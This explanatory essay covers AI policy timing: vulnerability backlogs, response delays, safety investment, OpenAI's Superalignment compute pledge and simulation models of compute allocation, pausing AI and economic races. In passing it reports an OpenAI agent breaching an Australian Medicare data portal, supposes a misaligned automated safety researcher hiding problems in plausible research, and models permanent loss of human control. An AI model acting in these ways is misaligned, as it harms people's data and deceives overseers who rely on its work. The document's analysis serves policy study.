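| Year | Flaws confirmed | Flaws repaired | Repaired as share of confirmed | Backlog at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 | 50% | 500 |
| 2 | 1,500 | 800 | 53% | 1,200 |
| 3 | 2,000 | 1,200 | 60% | 2,000 |
| 4 | 2,400 | 1,700 | 71% | 2,700 |

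Annual repairs more than triple, yet the backlog grows more than fivefold, because people still confirm more flaws than they repair.

The US standards agency NIST has had this problem with analysing flaws, a step that helps security staff decide what to repair first. Infosecurity Magazine's *NVD Revamps Operations as Vulnerability Reporting Surges* reports that the queue grew from about 17,000 flaws in August 2024 to 25,000 in March 2025. NIST analysed nearly 42,000 flaws in 2025, 45 percent more than in any earlier year, but still could not clear the queue (NIST, 2026). In April 2026 it announced that it would move all queued flaws published before March to the category "Not Scheduled". This makes the queue look shorter, although nobody has analysed those flaws. NIST still prioritises flaws that attackers are known to use.

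VulnCheck finds that attackers exploit about 1.4 percent of recorded flaws, and only two of the 442 it credits to Anthropic. The size of the backlog is therefore a poor measure of danger. A June 2026 directive for US federal agencies instead sets repair deadlines, as short as three days, based on whether attackers can reach a system from the internet, whether they already exploit the flaw, whether they can automate the attack and how much control it gives them.

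But a steady percentage of a growing total is a growing number. Google's researchers, whose count is much smaller, found 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). Attackers are also getting faster. The median time from a flaw's publication to its exploitation, as measured by VulnCheck, fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in the first half of 2026.

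Unpublished flaws are not safe indefinitely either. If open models trail by four to seven months in cyber capabilities, a flaw that only Mythos could find in April 2026 may have come within reach of an open model between August and November.

### Two ways to misread adoption

Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports that businesses are spending billions of dollars on AI tools, but most have not worked out what to do after giving workers access. Slow early adoption is weak evidence that AI will never matter much to most companies, because new technologies often spread along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as few potential users remain.

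A common formula for such a curve, with t in years, is

share of companies = final share ÷ (1 + c × 2^(−t))

where c sets the starting level. The table compares a technology that ends up in 80 percent of companies with one that ends up in 20 percent. Both start at 1 percent.

| Final share | Start | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 4 | Year 6 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.0% | 2.0% | 3.9% | 13.5% | 35.8% | 74.3% |
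| 20% | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.5% | 9.1% | 15.4% | 19.6% |

After two years the curves differ by less than half a percentage point, which is too little for most surveys to detect. Early figures also do not prove that a technology will eventually be used everywhere. Low average adoption is weak evidence that misuse is unlikely, because one capable group is enough to carry out an attack.

Download statistics can lead to a different error, confusing total downloads with new ones. Suppose developers in country A have had 1 billion downloads of their open models in total and gain 20 million a month, while those in country B have had 400 million and gain 50 million a month. Country A leads in total downloads, but country B leads in new ones and will catch up with A's total after 20 months if these rates hold. Today, one headline could correctly put A first and another could correctly put B first. A reader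 who didn't notice that they used different measures might think the lead had changed.

Which ranking is better depends on the question. Cumulative downloads never fall, so they still include models that people stopped using years ago. If people typically use a downloaded model for a year, B already has 600 million downloads in current use and A has 240 million, though these figures count downloads rather than users.

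### Do organisations set the pace?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and to transform society. But they argue that the speed of human and organisational change will limit how fast the effects arrive. For example, AI may speed up drug discovery while clinical trials still take years. They want reformers to ask how to make trials faster, rather than assume the delay is permanent or irrelevant.

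*The Organizational AI Gap* (Mollick, 2026) gives evidence that fits this view. Executives at companies that adopted AI aggressively describe teams of two or three people who have become ten to a hundred times more productive, without any company-wide boom. Mollick thinks this is largely because AI tools serve one person at a time, whereas companies depend on people working together.

The same evidence can support the opposite conclusion. If three people can do the work of a department, they can start their own company, and the economy can change without old firms reorganising. Kapoor and colleagues also describe a stronger opposing view, common among the heads of AI companies, that superintelligence would overcome such obstacles.

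The speed of change depends largely on what causes each delay. AI could write a trial's protocol and analyse its results in hours, but doctors would still have to wait to see how patients respond. Change can be very fast where there is little to wait for. Mollick reports that a mathematician working with Anthropic's newest model proved the Riemann hypothesis only weeks after betting markets had put the date of a proof at 2035. Kapoor and colleagues see a growing difference between tasks like this, where success is easy to verify, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers rejected the papers.

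Slow organisational change delays the spread of AI, but it also creates a security risk. A hospital has to test a software update, schedule it and install it on every machine, while a small criminal group can start using a new model the day it comes out. If Kapoor and colleagues are right that organisations change slowly, their case for making resilience central to AI policy is stronger, because defenders will need more time than attackers are likely to give them.

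## Safety investment that pays off late

If defenders usually need more time than attackers give them, they have to start some work before anyone can show it is needed. Many people prefer the simpler rule of waiting for clear evidence of danger before acting. How well this rule works depends on how long it takes to turn money into safety knowledge and how long that knowledge stays useful.

### What builds safety knowledge and what erodes it

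Safety knowledge can shrink even on a steady budget, because tests go out of date. Suppose researchers produce ten good tests a year and each stays useful for two years. By Little's law, they will have about 20 working tests at any time. If developers replace their models twice as fast and each test lasts only one year, the same budget supports only ten working tests, a decline that someone tracking only the budget would miss.

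Trained people can leave too. Fortune (2024) named eight of the safety researchers who had left OpenAI, including cofounder John Schulman. A researcher who moves to another developer stays in the field, but their unfinished projects may end when they leave.

Published estimates of safety staff and spending are rough. Olson (2026) estimates in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t* that the people working on AI safety might fit on a single transatlantic flight, which would mean a few hundred. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic alone spent about $9.7 billion in 2025, including $4.1 billion on training models. If 300 safety researchers cost $1 million each per year, the total would equal about 7 percent of that training spending. But salaries leave out the computing power that safety researchers use, and Anthropic's training spending may include some of that computing power.

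Publications give another partial measure. *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* finds that safety's share of published research has been rising at OpenAI and falling at Anthropic. The share can fall even as the number of safety papers grows. A company that goes from 40 safety papers out of 100 to 60 out of 200 publishes 50 percent more of them, but their share drops from 40 to 30 percent. Papers are also an inflow, so even a rising number does not show whether safety knowledge is being added faster than it goes out of date.

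### Adding up the delays

Several steps come between clear evidence and the response to it. Waiting for clear evidence seems safe if people imagine that the response comes soon after. This table is based on invented durations and an assumed doubling of installed compute every nine months.

| Step | Months taken | Months since the danger appeared | Installed compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| The danger appears | – | 0 | 100 |
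| Researchers notice it | 3 | 3 | 126 |
| They report it to the government | 2 | 5 | 147 |
| Officials decide what to do | 4 | 9 | 200 |
| Legislators fund the work | 3 | 12 | 252 |
| New staff learn the job | 6 | 18 | 400 |
| Their research produces results | 6 | 24 | 635 |

No step takes more than six months, yet installed compute grows 6.35-fold before the first results arrive. The remedy was designed for the models of month 0, but developers now have the chips to train much larger models or run many more copies. The danger has not necessarily grown by the same factor. Even if chip sales had stopped growing in month 0, the stock would have nearly tripled. As with carbon dioxide, waiting looks safe to anyone who assumes that the problem stops growing once people respond to it.

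Some of these steps can happen before the danger appears. If the money and trained staff are already in place, the response takes 15 months instead of 24. The nine months saved equal one doubling time, so installed compute reaches 317 instead of 635. Preparing this way does not commit anyone to a restriction that might prove unnecessary.

Real delays can be as long as those in the table. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal, but the government did not learn of it until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable".

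Laws can take longer to have an effect. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that the European Union has postponed the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, 16 and 24 months after the postponement became law. In the United States, a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act would let the government limit how fast AI capabilities grow. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Installed compute would quadruple in that time at the rate in the table.

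These examples concern different countries and different problems, so they cannot be added up to estimate the total delay. Some of the delay is also useful, because companies can use a grace period to prepare, and a rule protects no one if it takes effect before anybody knows how to follow it.

Waiting for evidence works well when the response is quick and the damage is reversible. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can therefore reasonably wait for stronger evidence than one about to publish the weights.

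### A game about investing before an attack

*Decision-Making and Biases in Cybersecurity Capability Development* (Jalali, 2017) tests whether experience teaches managers to allow for such delays. It uses a computer game in which players run a company's cybersecurity for five simulated years. At the start of each year, they choose how much of the IT budget to spend on preventing, detecting and recovering from attacks, up to 5 percent for each. Players try to earn the highest total profit.

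Spending on security reduces profit immediately, but the protection builds up gradually. The company has 100 computer systems and suffers five attacks. One compromised system cuts profit by 10 percent, and 25 compromised at once cut it by half. Players who invest early in all three kinds of protection earn less at first but more once the attacks begin. Those who wait for an attack have to build their defences while they are losing money.

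The players were 38 professionals at a cybersecurity conference, with an average of 15 years' experience, and 29 master's students with none. Everyone played for ten minutes with attacks at fixed times, then ten minutes with attacks of random timing and strength. They could restart as often as they liked, and the two groups completed 1,479 runs. Jalali compared each player's best result and found no significant difference between professionals and students with either kind of attack.

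With only 67 players, the study could have missed a modest advantage for the professionals. Comparing best results also hides first-attempt mistakes, which matter more in real life because a company cannot replay the past five years. Still, 15 years of experience did not produce a large advantage in a game about the professionals' own field.

Jalali also concludes that the professionals learned from repeated play, because those who completed more runs had significantly better best scores. This is weak evidence, since anyone who plays more often has more chances of a high best score, even without learning anything. The correlations were also slightly higher for the students (0.39 and 0.34) than for the professionals (0.35 and 0.32). The students' correlations were not statistically significant, but there were fewer students.

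The game is easier than real safety planning because its protection never wears out. Money spent in the first year still helps in the fifth, whereas AI safety researchers have to keep replacing methods that no longer work on new models.

### The capability trap

Managers may also neglect work whose benefits come late because cutting it seems to help. Repenning and Sterman (2001) call this the capability trap in *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened*. They conducted more than a dozen case studies in industries from semiconductors to oil, and built simulation models of what they saw. In their account, output depends on hours worked and on capability, or output per hour. Maintenance, training and improvement add to capability, which declines as machines age and procedures go out of date.

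In an invented example of this effect, a team works 40 hours a week, 30 on production and 10 on improvement. An hour of production yields one unit when capability is at its starting level of 100. Each weekly hour of improvement adds one point of capability a month, and the team loses a tenth of its capability every month, so gains and losses balance at first. The table shows weekly output after the team changes how it divides its time.

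| Hours on production and improvement | Month 1 | Month 4 | Month 7 | Month 13 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 and 10 (no change) | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.0 |
| 35 and 5 (less improvement) | 35.0 | 30.3 | 26.8 | 22.4 | 17.5 |
| 25 and 15 (more improvement) | 25.0 | 28.4 | 30.9 | 34.0 | 37.5 |

The team that cuts improvement work produces more for four months and less after that. By the end of the eighth month, the shortfall has offset the entire early gain. A manager who judged the results after one quarter would call the cut a success and cancel the better plan as a failure.

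Managers get caught in the trap when they respond to falling output by cutting improvement work again. Repenning and Sterman explain why they may not notice the cause. Suppose a manager demands more output, and staff find six extra hours a week, two by taking fewer breaks and four by skipping training and improvement. The manager sees six hours' worth of extra output and concludes that people had been slacking. When capability declines months later, the manager blames the staff again and increases the pressure. Improvement takes a few months to show results for simple machinery, but it can take several years for something as complex as product development.

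Landry and Sterman's *The Capability Trap* extends the idea to public services. A former head of the Washington transit authority recalled that two-thirds of the people due at a safety training session would not show up, because their managers needed them for something "more important". Neglected equipment often fails without warning, because many defects cause no minor breakdowns before a serious one. Landry and Sterman present these cases as reasons for further research, not as proof, and they warn that organisations can spiral downwards for other reasons.

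An AI developer could fall into the trap by moving staff from designing new tests to checking the next release. It would release the model sooner, and its old tests would keep working for a while. Martin (2025), in *How AI Can Help System Dynamics (SD)*, applies the trap to AI product development but gives no measurements. He does quote a comment that fits the pattern, from a product manager at a technology company who loved a workshop on systems thinking but then found that learning the method would take too much of the team's time.

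### When tests fall behind the systems they test

Waiting for clear evidence assumes that evidence will appear soon after the danger does. Whether it does depends on earlier spending on tests. Bova, Di Stefano and Han (2024) model this problem mathematically in *Quantifying Detection Rates for Dangerous Capabilities*. They place AI systems on a single scale of danger, from 0 to 10, and suppose that a government wants to know when a system passes level 5. Each part of the scale has its own tests, and their sensitivity determines how likely they are to detect a system that has reached that part. A system's estimated danger is the highest level that any test has detected.

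The chance that every test misses a system that has passed the threshold is

chance of missing it = e^(−S)

where S is the sensitivity of the tests, added up over all the levels between the threshold and the system's true level. If sensitivity is 0.5 per level and the system has reached level 10, S is 2.5 and the chance of missing it is 8 percent. If the tests above level 6 have a sensitivity of only 0.1, S falls to 0.9.

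| Tests | Chance of missing it with weaker tests (0.5) | Chance of missing it with stronger tests (2) |
|---|---|---|
| Equally sensitive at every level | 8% | Less than 0.01% |
| Sensitivity falls to 0.1 above level 6 | 41% | 9% |
| Same fall, but the government sets its threshold far above level 6 | More than 80% | More than 80% |

Good tests for today's dangers are little help with a threshold beyond those dangers. But if researchers tested only for high levels of danger, they would not see systems approaching the threshold, and governments would have less time to prepare. Bova and colleagues recommend splitting a limited budget between tests for the current level and tests for more severe dangers.

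They also simulate what happens if competition between developers reduces spending on new tests. The tests developers paid for earlier keep the estimates accurate for a while, but once AI systems become more dangerous than those tests can detect, the estimates fall further and further behind. This pattern is especially misleading because the tests have a good record until shortly before they fail. Starting late is also expensive because researchers must build the same tests in less time and with less information about how fast the danger has been growing.

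The model's numbers are illustrative, and Bova and colleagues say they could not work out the sensitivity of real tests from published results. They also assume, rather than measure, a fall in spending on new tests. The modelled tests never raise false alarms, although false alarms are one of the main reasons for wanting more evidence before acting. The model does show that a policy of waiting for evidence needs early spending on the tests that would provide it.

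### What OpenAI's 20 percent pledge covered

Promises of early spending can also be smaller than they sound. In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how to control AI much smarter than people. *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) promised the work "20% of the compute we’ve secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" fixed the amount while the company's total kept growing. Suppose OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in July 2023 and its total then quadrupled every year.

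| | July 2023 | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total computing power | 100 | 400 | 1,600 | 25,600 |
| Amount promised | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Promised amount as share of total | 20% | 5% | 1.25% | 0.08% |
| What 20% of the current total would be | 20 | 80 | 320 | 5,120 |

Fourfold growth is close to what OpenAI achieved in 2024 and 2025. Its growth was slower when measured by the electrical power of its data centres, at about threefold a year from 2023 to 2025, according to Epoch AI. At the threefold rate, the promised amount would be 2.2 percent of the total after two years.

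The schedule was also unclear. Kahn (2024), in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, cites a source who said that nobody told the team whether to expect 20 percent every year for four years, 5 percent a year, or very little until the fourth year. Under the first reading, the team would get four times as much computing power as under the second. Leaving most of the computing power until the last year would delay whatever the team learned from using it.

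The team got far less than any of these readings suggested. Six people familiar with its work told Kahn that it never came close to 20 percent of the July 2023 total and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for more chips. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then disbanded the team and moved its roughly 25 remaining members to other work. The team had published experiments on using a weaker AI model to control a stronger one, but one source said the shortage of chips held back its more ambitious ideas.

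The sources were anonymous, and OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's request for comment. It later told US senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover safety work across the company, and that it was still upholding it. This has some support, since OpenAI said in its 2023 announcement that many teams would contribute. But OpenAI also called the new team its main research bet, so denying chips to that team was hard to reconcile with the spirit of the promise. The four-year pledge runs until July 2027, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI is keeping the literal promise without figures from the company.

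The refusals resemble the capability trap, in which urgent work crowds out work that pays off later. Company politics could also explain them. Most of the sources said the shortage got worse after Sutskever voted to remove Sam Altman as chief executive in November 2023, though one said it had existed from the beginning.

A more useful pledge would state what total the percentage applies to, when the company will provide the computing power and who can check. In August 2026 OpenAI gave another figure of 20 percent, this time for the computing overhead of new safety monitoring (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). If that means an extra 20 units for every 100 units of monitored work, monitoring takes a sixth of the combined total. Unlike the 2023 pledge, this amount grows with the company's work. But monitoring protects only while the company keeps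 paying for it, whereas research can stay useful after the spending stops.

### The case for spending later

People who would rather spend later have good reasons. Researchers can study advanced models directly once they exist. Before then, researchers have to guess which dangers will matter and may spend years on a problem that never arises. After Leike resigned, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described an approach that relied more on testing models under development and less on theories about future ones.

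AI may also make safety research much cheaper. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that the company has an automated "research intern". This system can carry out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028 and says this researcher could also work on safety.

Falling costs and obsolescence together can make waiting look very attractive. Suppose that each year the cost of research halves and 30 percent of existing safety knowledge goes out of date. Today $100 million buys 100 units of knowledge, of which 49 are still useful two years later. The same money spent in two years buys 400 units, more than eight times the 49 that would remain from spending today.

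Spending early is better if anyone needs the knowledge sooner. After 18 months, the early spender still has 59 units and the late spender has none. Spending later is therefore best if people know roughly when the danger will arrive and can produce the research quickly at that point.

### Work that more money cannot speed up

Some research has to happen in order, however large the budget, because researchers cannot check a model before it exists. In 2023, OpenAI planned to build an automated safety researcher by developing a training method, checking the resulting model, and then testing the whole process by deliberately training misaligned models to see whether its methods caught them.

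Suppose a research programme would take people 24 months, and an automated researcher that arrives in 15 months could do the work ten times as fast. If the whole programme can be sped up, waiting is faster, because the work would then take only 2.4 months, for a total of 17.4. But if 12 of the 24 months go to something AI cannot speed up, such as observing a system over a year of use, the programme would take 13.2 months after the 15-month wait, which is longer in total than starting now. In this example, starting now is faster than waiting whenever more than about seven months of the programme cannot be sped up. Starting now and handing over the remaining work when the automated researcher arrives would be faster still.

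Training researchers also takes time. If a field has 100 experienced researchers and each can train one newcomer every two years, the field can at most double every two years. Reaching 800 would take six years, even with unlimited money. Automated researchers might reduce how many people are needed, but OpenAI says its staff still set research priorities and judge which results to pursue.

A misaligned automated safety researcher might produce plausible research that hides a problem, so the methods for checking it have to be ready before anyone relies on its results. An automated researcher can also work on making AI more capable, so its arrival could speed up the development of dangerous AI as well as safety research.

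Early safety knowledge, if it lasts, also protects every later model. If a developer releases four models a year, a safety method that arrives two years sooner covers eight more of them. How much this is worth depends on the kind of protection. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) compares prevention with detection in a theoretical model of attackers and defenders who both use AI. Removing an AI agent's ability to do something catastrophic protects against attackers of any skill, while detection has to improve each time attackers do. For example, if a bank's agents have no way to make irreversible payments, even a very skilled attacker cannot trick them into making one.

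Nagaraj and Lee conclude that only prevention works against irreversible harm, but they assume that no reviewer can catch an irreversible action before it happens. Where a person can review a payment before it goes out, detection is worth more than it is in their model. Their numbers are illustrative.

The case for waiting is therefore strongest for work that is quick to do and soon out of date, such as a test written for one model. It is weakest for training people, setting up ways to report incidents and finding methods that will work on many generations of models. A funder with a fixed budget can pay for the slow, lasting work first and save some money for tests of models that do not exist yet.

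## What simulation models of AI policy have shown

A funder who divides money between lasting research and tests for future AI models is managing several stocks that affect one another. Researchers have begun to write such choices as equations and simulate them. Most of these simulations appeared in 2026 and describe events that have not happened, and none has a record of successful forecasts. Researchers can still use them to work out what a set of assumptions implies, including consequences they did not expect.

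### Dividing computing power among research, safety and customers

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power among safety research, serving customers, and capability research, which makes its models stronger. A regulator wants more safety research and has to decide which of the other two uses should lose computing power to it.

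The model follows three stocks. Installed compute doubles every six months whatever the regulator does. Capability, F, rises from 0, when AI can automate coding, to 1, when it outperforms top human experts. Safety knowledge, S, starts at zero and never wears out. If K is installed compute, x is the share spent on capability research and s is the share spent on safety, the main equations are

capability gained per month = φ(F) × √(xK)

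safety knowledge gained per month = 0.086 × [½ + ½√(s ÷ 5%)]

danger per month = (state risk + step risk × capability gained per month) × e^(−S)

Stronger models are better researchers, so the factor φ(F) makes research ten times as fast by the end. The danger is a permanent loss of human control over AI. State risk comes from having a model of a given capability in use, and step risk comes from training a stronger one. Adding 0.69 to S halves all later danger. Half of the company's normal learning about safety needs no dedicated computing power, and the other half has diminishing returns to computing power, so doubling safety's share from 5 to 10 percent speeds up learning by only a fifth.

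Gan assumed that at "full speed" the company uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety and 45 percent for customers. Gan took two other figures from the AI Futures Project's worked example: the 18 months the company takes to go from F = 0 to F = 1, and the 75 percent probability of catastrophe along the way. Gan set the speed of safety learning so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that probability to 40 percent, another of the project's judgments. Both probabilities are inputs, so the model cannot confirm them.

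Halving the research share slows research by 29 percent at any given moment. If computing power did not grow, this would delay the final model by 7.5 months. With growth, the delay is only 4.1 months because, as in a pause, the company has more chips by the time it reaches each later stage.

Gan then let the regulator take 11.5 percent of the value of the services customers would have received during the 18 months. The table shows the effect if capability research keeps its full 50 percent.

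| Safety's share of computing power | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 5% throughout (full speed) | 75.0% |
| 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
| 25.8% until F = 0.3, then 5% | 52.1% |
| More than a third at first, falling in steps to 5% by F = 0.5 | 51.0% |

Customers lose the same amount in the last three rows, so better timing alone lowers the probability from 57.7 to 51 percent. Knowledge gained early reduces the danger for longer, and customers lose less by giving up computing power early, when the company has fewer chips and its models are worse.

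If the probability at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75, the same approach lowers it to 14 percent. In both cases, the danger added up over the 18 months falls by nearly half, so somebody who thinks the AI Futures Project's 75 percent is far too high can still accept Gan's advice on timing.

Gan's weakest assumption is that the danger ends when the company finishes its strongest model. Gan also tested fixed shares that a regulator might choose before knowing how safety research works. In a version where the danger continues after that model is finished and customers can use all the computing power that research frees, the chosen shares still leave a 99 percent probability of catastrophe.

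### Why other growth models favour later spending

Economic growth models by Charles Jones (2016) and Leopold Aschenbrenner (2020) lead to the opposite advice on timing. In their models, extra consumption matters less to people as they get richer. If its value falls fast enough, giving some up for safety gets easier, and society should move resources towards safety as it gets richer.

Gan gives three reasons for the difference. A given loss of services counts equally against the regulator's budget at every date, even if customers are receiving far more by then. The danger ends after 18 months, so little of it remains to be reduced by knowledge gained late. Learning depends on the share of computing power used for safety, not the amount. A company that devotes 5 percent of its computing power to safety throughout uses eight times as much for it in month 18 as in month 0 but learns no faster.

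The last assumption is easy to doubt, because researchers with eight times as many chips can run more experiments. If the part of learning that uses chips grew with the square root of installed compute, the growth of the stock would no longer be a reason to spend early, but the other two reasons would remain.

Gan also calculates how fast safety research would have to improve for spending on it later to be the better choice. The research's productivity would need to grow by more than 5.5 percent a month to keep up with the rising value of serving customers, and faster still to make up for the shrinking danger ahead. If the cost of research halved every year, as in the earlier example of waiting, productivity would grow by 5.8 percent a month, only slightly above the 5.5 percent minimum.

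### When capability research should pay

Customers lose services immediately when computing power is taken from them. Taking it from capability research instead delays better models and the day when research ends and its chips can serve customers. But slower research also gives safety researchers more time before each new level of capability, so at Gan's baseline a unit of computing power taken from research reduces danger by 25 percent more than one taken from customers.

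The better source of computing power for extra safety research depends on how much of the freed computing power customers could use at the end. Gan puts the threshold at 63.5 percent of the company's total. If customers could use more than that, the computing power for extra safety research should come from their share alone. If they could use less, some should also come from capability research. For example, if customers could never use more than their original 45 percent, the best constant split would cut capability research to 40.7 percent and lower the probability of catastrophe to 54.8 percent instead of 57.7 percent.

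The line moves a long way when the assumptions change.

| Change to the baseline | Dividing line |
|---|---|
| None | 63.5% |
| Capability research starts with 35% of computing power | 46.6% |
| Capability research starts with 65% | 97.4% |
| Extra services lose value more slowly | 42.9% |
| Extra services lose value faster | 239.9% |
| Customers give up 34.5% of services instead of 11.5% | 106.5% |

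When the line is above 100 percent, capability research is the better source of resources for safety, however much customers could use. Gan's best evidence about a real company comes from Anthropic's accounts, in which paying customers received at most 27 percent of computing spending in the first half of 2026. At least 73 percent went to research, model development, internal use and free users. In the model, resources for safety should come from research whenever research's share exceeds 64 percent, so Gan concludes that a company like this should fund safety by slowing capability research. However, the accounts do not separate free users from research, so research's share could be below 64 percent.

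Gan's companion paper, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), uses the same equations to study other rules. One of them is a deliberate delay, under which a company would have to do its research with the model it had some months earlier. The delay weakens the reinforcing loop in which better models speed up the research that produces the next model.

### Growth and its limiter

Gan's regulator can see how the company uses its chips and make it obey at once. A team at the 2026 AI Safety Camp, a research programme, modelled the slower process by which a government comes to act at all. WillPetillo, lwen2027 and colleagues, in *Systems Dynamics Model for Pausing AI*, describe four sets of loops:

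- AI capabilities help to produce further capabilities and attract investment.
- Safety research benefits from better AI but has to control ever more powerful systems.
- Harm and loss of control make the public angry, which leads to regulation that limits capabilities.
- Activists speed up the step from harm to regulation, while companies with money at stake obstruct it.

Nearly everything in the model is measured on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 means full artificial general intelligence for capabilities. The team based the model on their beliefs about causes rather than fitting it to data, and reconsidered the logic whenever a simulation's outcome seemed implausible. This is the model's weakest point, because the team cannot always tell by intuition whether a surprising result is a mistake or a discovery. They also lacked the time and tools for a sensitivity analysis, which would vary the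 inputs systematically to see which conclusions hold.

Concern can weaken at every step between an incident and a law. If there are five steps and each passes on 80 percent of the concern it receives, about a third of the original concern remains after the last one. WillPetillo and colleagues therefore value any measure that removes or shortens a step, even one that looks too mild to matter, such as a law requiring companies to report incidents.

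Their clearest result comes from a much smaller model with two stocks, capacity and whatever limits it. They describe its behaviour in words, and the following equations are a reconstruction from that description:

C′ = a(C − L)

L′ = k(C − L)

C is capacity, L is the limiter, and C′ and L′ are their changes per year. The gap between them drives both. The number a says how strongly the gap makes capacity grow, and k says how strongly it makes the limiter grow. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

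(C − L)′ = (a − k)(C − L)

so the gap grows if k is less than a, stays constant if they are equal, and shrinks if k is greater. The table starts with a capacity of 2 and a limiter of 1, and sets a to 1 per year.

| k per year | Gap after 3 years | Capacity after 3 years | Capacity in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4.5 | 9.0 | Grows exponentially |
| 1 | 1.0 | 5.0 | Grows by 1 a year |
| 1.1 | 0.7 | 4.6 | Levels off at 12 |
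| 2 | 0.05 | 2.95 | Levels off at 3 |

The limiter grows in every row, so an increase in regulation does not show that regulation will be enough. After three years, the cases with k at 1 and 1.1 are hard to tell apart, although capacity will eventually stop growing in only one of them. The starting values and absolute speed affect how high capacity gets and when, but not which kind of path it follows.

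The lost concern in the earlier example also applies here. If a government would respond with k = 2 to all of the public's concern, but only a third of that concern reaches it, k falls to about 0.66, and a limiter that would have stopped growth no longer does.

### Adding a delay to the limiter

In these equations the limiter responds to the gap as it is now, whereas real governments respond to what they learned some time ago. To add this, let the limiter respond to the gap as it was T years earlier. This delay is a further illustration and not part of the AI Safety Camp model. The gap then follows

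(C − L)′ = a × (gap now) − k × (gap T years ago)

With a = 1 and k = 2, the limiter closes the gap if it has no delay. The next table shows a gap of 1 that opens suddenly in year 0. A negative number means the limiter exceeds capacity.

| Delay | Year 0 | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 6 months | 1.0 | 1.1 | −0.9 | −0.1 | 0.5 | −0.2 |
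| 9 months | 1.0 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −3.6 | −0.1 | 6.1 |

With a delay of six months, the gap swings but the swings die out, while a delay of nine months makes each swing larger than the last. The limiter keeps tightening in response to a gap that has already closed, then keeps loosening after a new one has opened. The car dealer in the first section made the same mistake with her orders.

The boundary between shrinking and growing swings lies at

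longest workable delay = arccos(a ÷ k) ÷ √(k² − a²)

with the angle in radians. For a = 1 and k = 2 this is 0.60 years, or about 7 months.

| k per year (a = 1) | Longest workable delay |
|---|---|
| 1.1 | 11.3 months |
| 1.5 | 9.0 months |
| 2 | 7.3 months |
| 4 | 4.1 months |

A stronger response works only with a shorter delay, because it does more damage when it is based on old information. A weaker response can work with a longer delay but takes longer to close the gap. With a = 1, no value of k works once the delay reaches 12 months. A government that noticed a problem late could not make up for this by reacting more strongly, and the 24-month response calculated in the section on safety investment would be too slow at any strength.

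The seven-month figure comes from invented values of a and k, so it is not an estimate for any real government. The equations also let capacity shrink whenever the limiter exceeds it. That might describe how much research a company does, but it is wrong for copies of published weights.

### A race between two economies

Governments that consider limiting AI often worry that a rival will get ahead and stay ahead. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the research organisation RAND, models when this would happen. One economy leads and the other follows. Sytsma tracks the leader's advantage in technology, in how widely it uses AI, and in hardware. Leaving out the temporary head start that begins the race, the equations are

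change in technology lead = λx × technology lead + β × usable deployment lead

change in deployment lead = ρ × technology lead + λz × deployment lead − hardware penalty

change in hardware lead = μ × income lead + λh × hardware lead

All leads are natural logarithms, so a lead of 0.69 means the leader has twice as much as the follower. "Usable" means the deployment lead counts only as far as the hardware lead supports it. The penalty applies when deployment outruns hardware. A negative λ means a lead fades by itself as the follower copies and catches up. The other Greek letters link the leads: wider use improves AI (β), better AI is used more widely (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ).

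A lead can grow even if each part of it would fade on its own. Suppose λx and λz are both −0.2, β and ρ are both 0.3, and hardware is plentiful. If the technology and deployment leads are both 0.5, copying reduces each by 0.1 a year, but each also adds 0.15 to the other. Both leads therefore grow by 0.05, or 10 percent, in a year. In general, this happens when β × ρ exceeds λx × λz.

A hardware shortage does not always help the follower either. It slows the leader at first, but a richer leader can spend more on new data centres and widen its lead by building up a stock of hardware that the follower cannot afford to match.

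Nobody knows the right values for most of these numbers, so Sytsma ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats the calculation with inputs drawn at random from chosen ranges. The 4,000 runs covered head starts of 3 to 24 months and two speeds at which investment responds to income.

| Outcome | Runs | Share |
|---|---|---|
| The lead fades | 844 | 21% |
| The lead grows, but income stays less than 100 times the follower's after 20 years | 1,132 | 28% |
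| The leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years | 2,024 | 51% |

In the middle group, the leader's income was on average only about 30 percent higher after 20 years, so a lead that grows by itself can remain small for that long.

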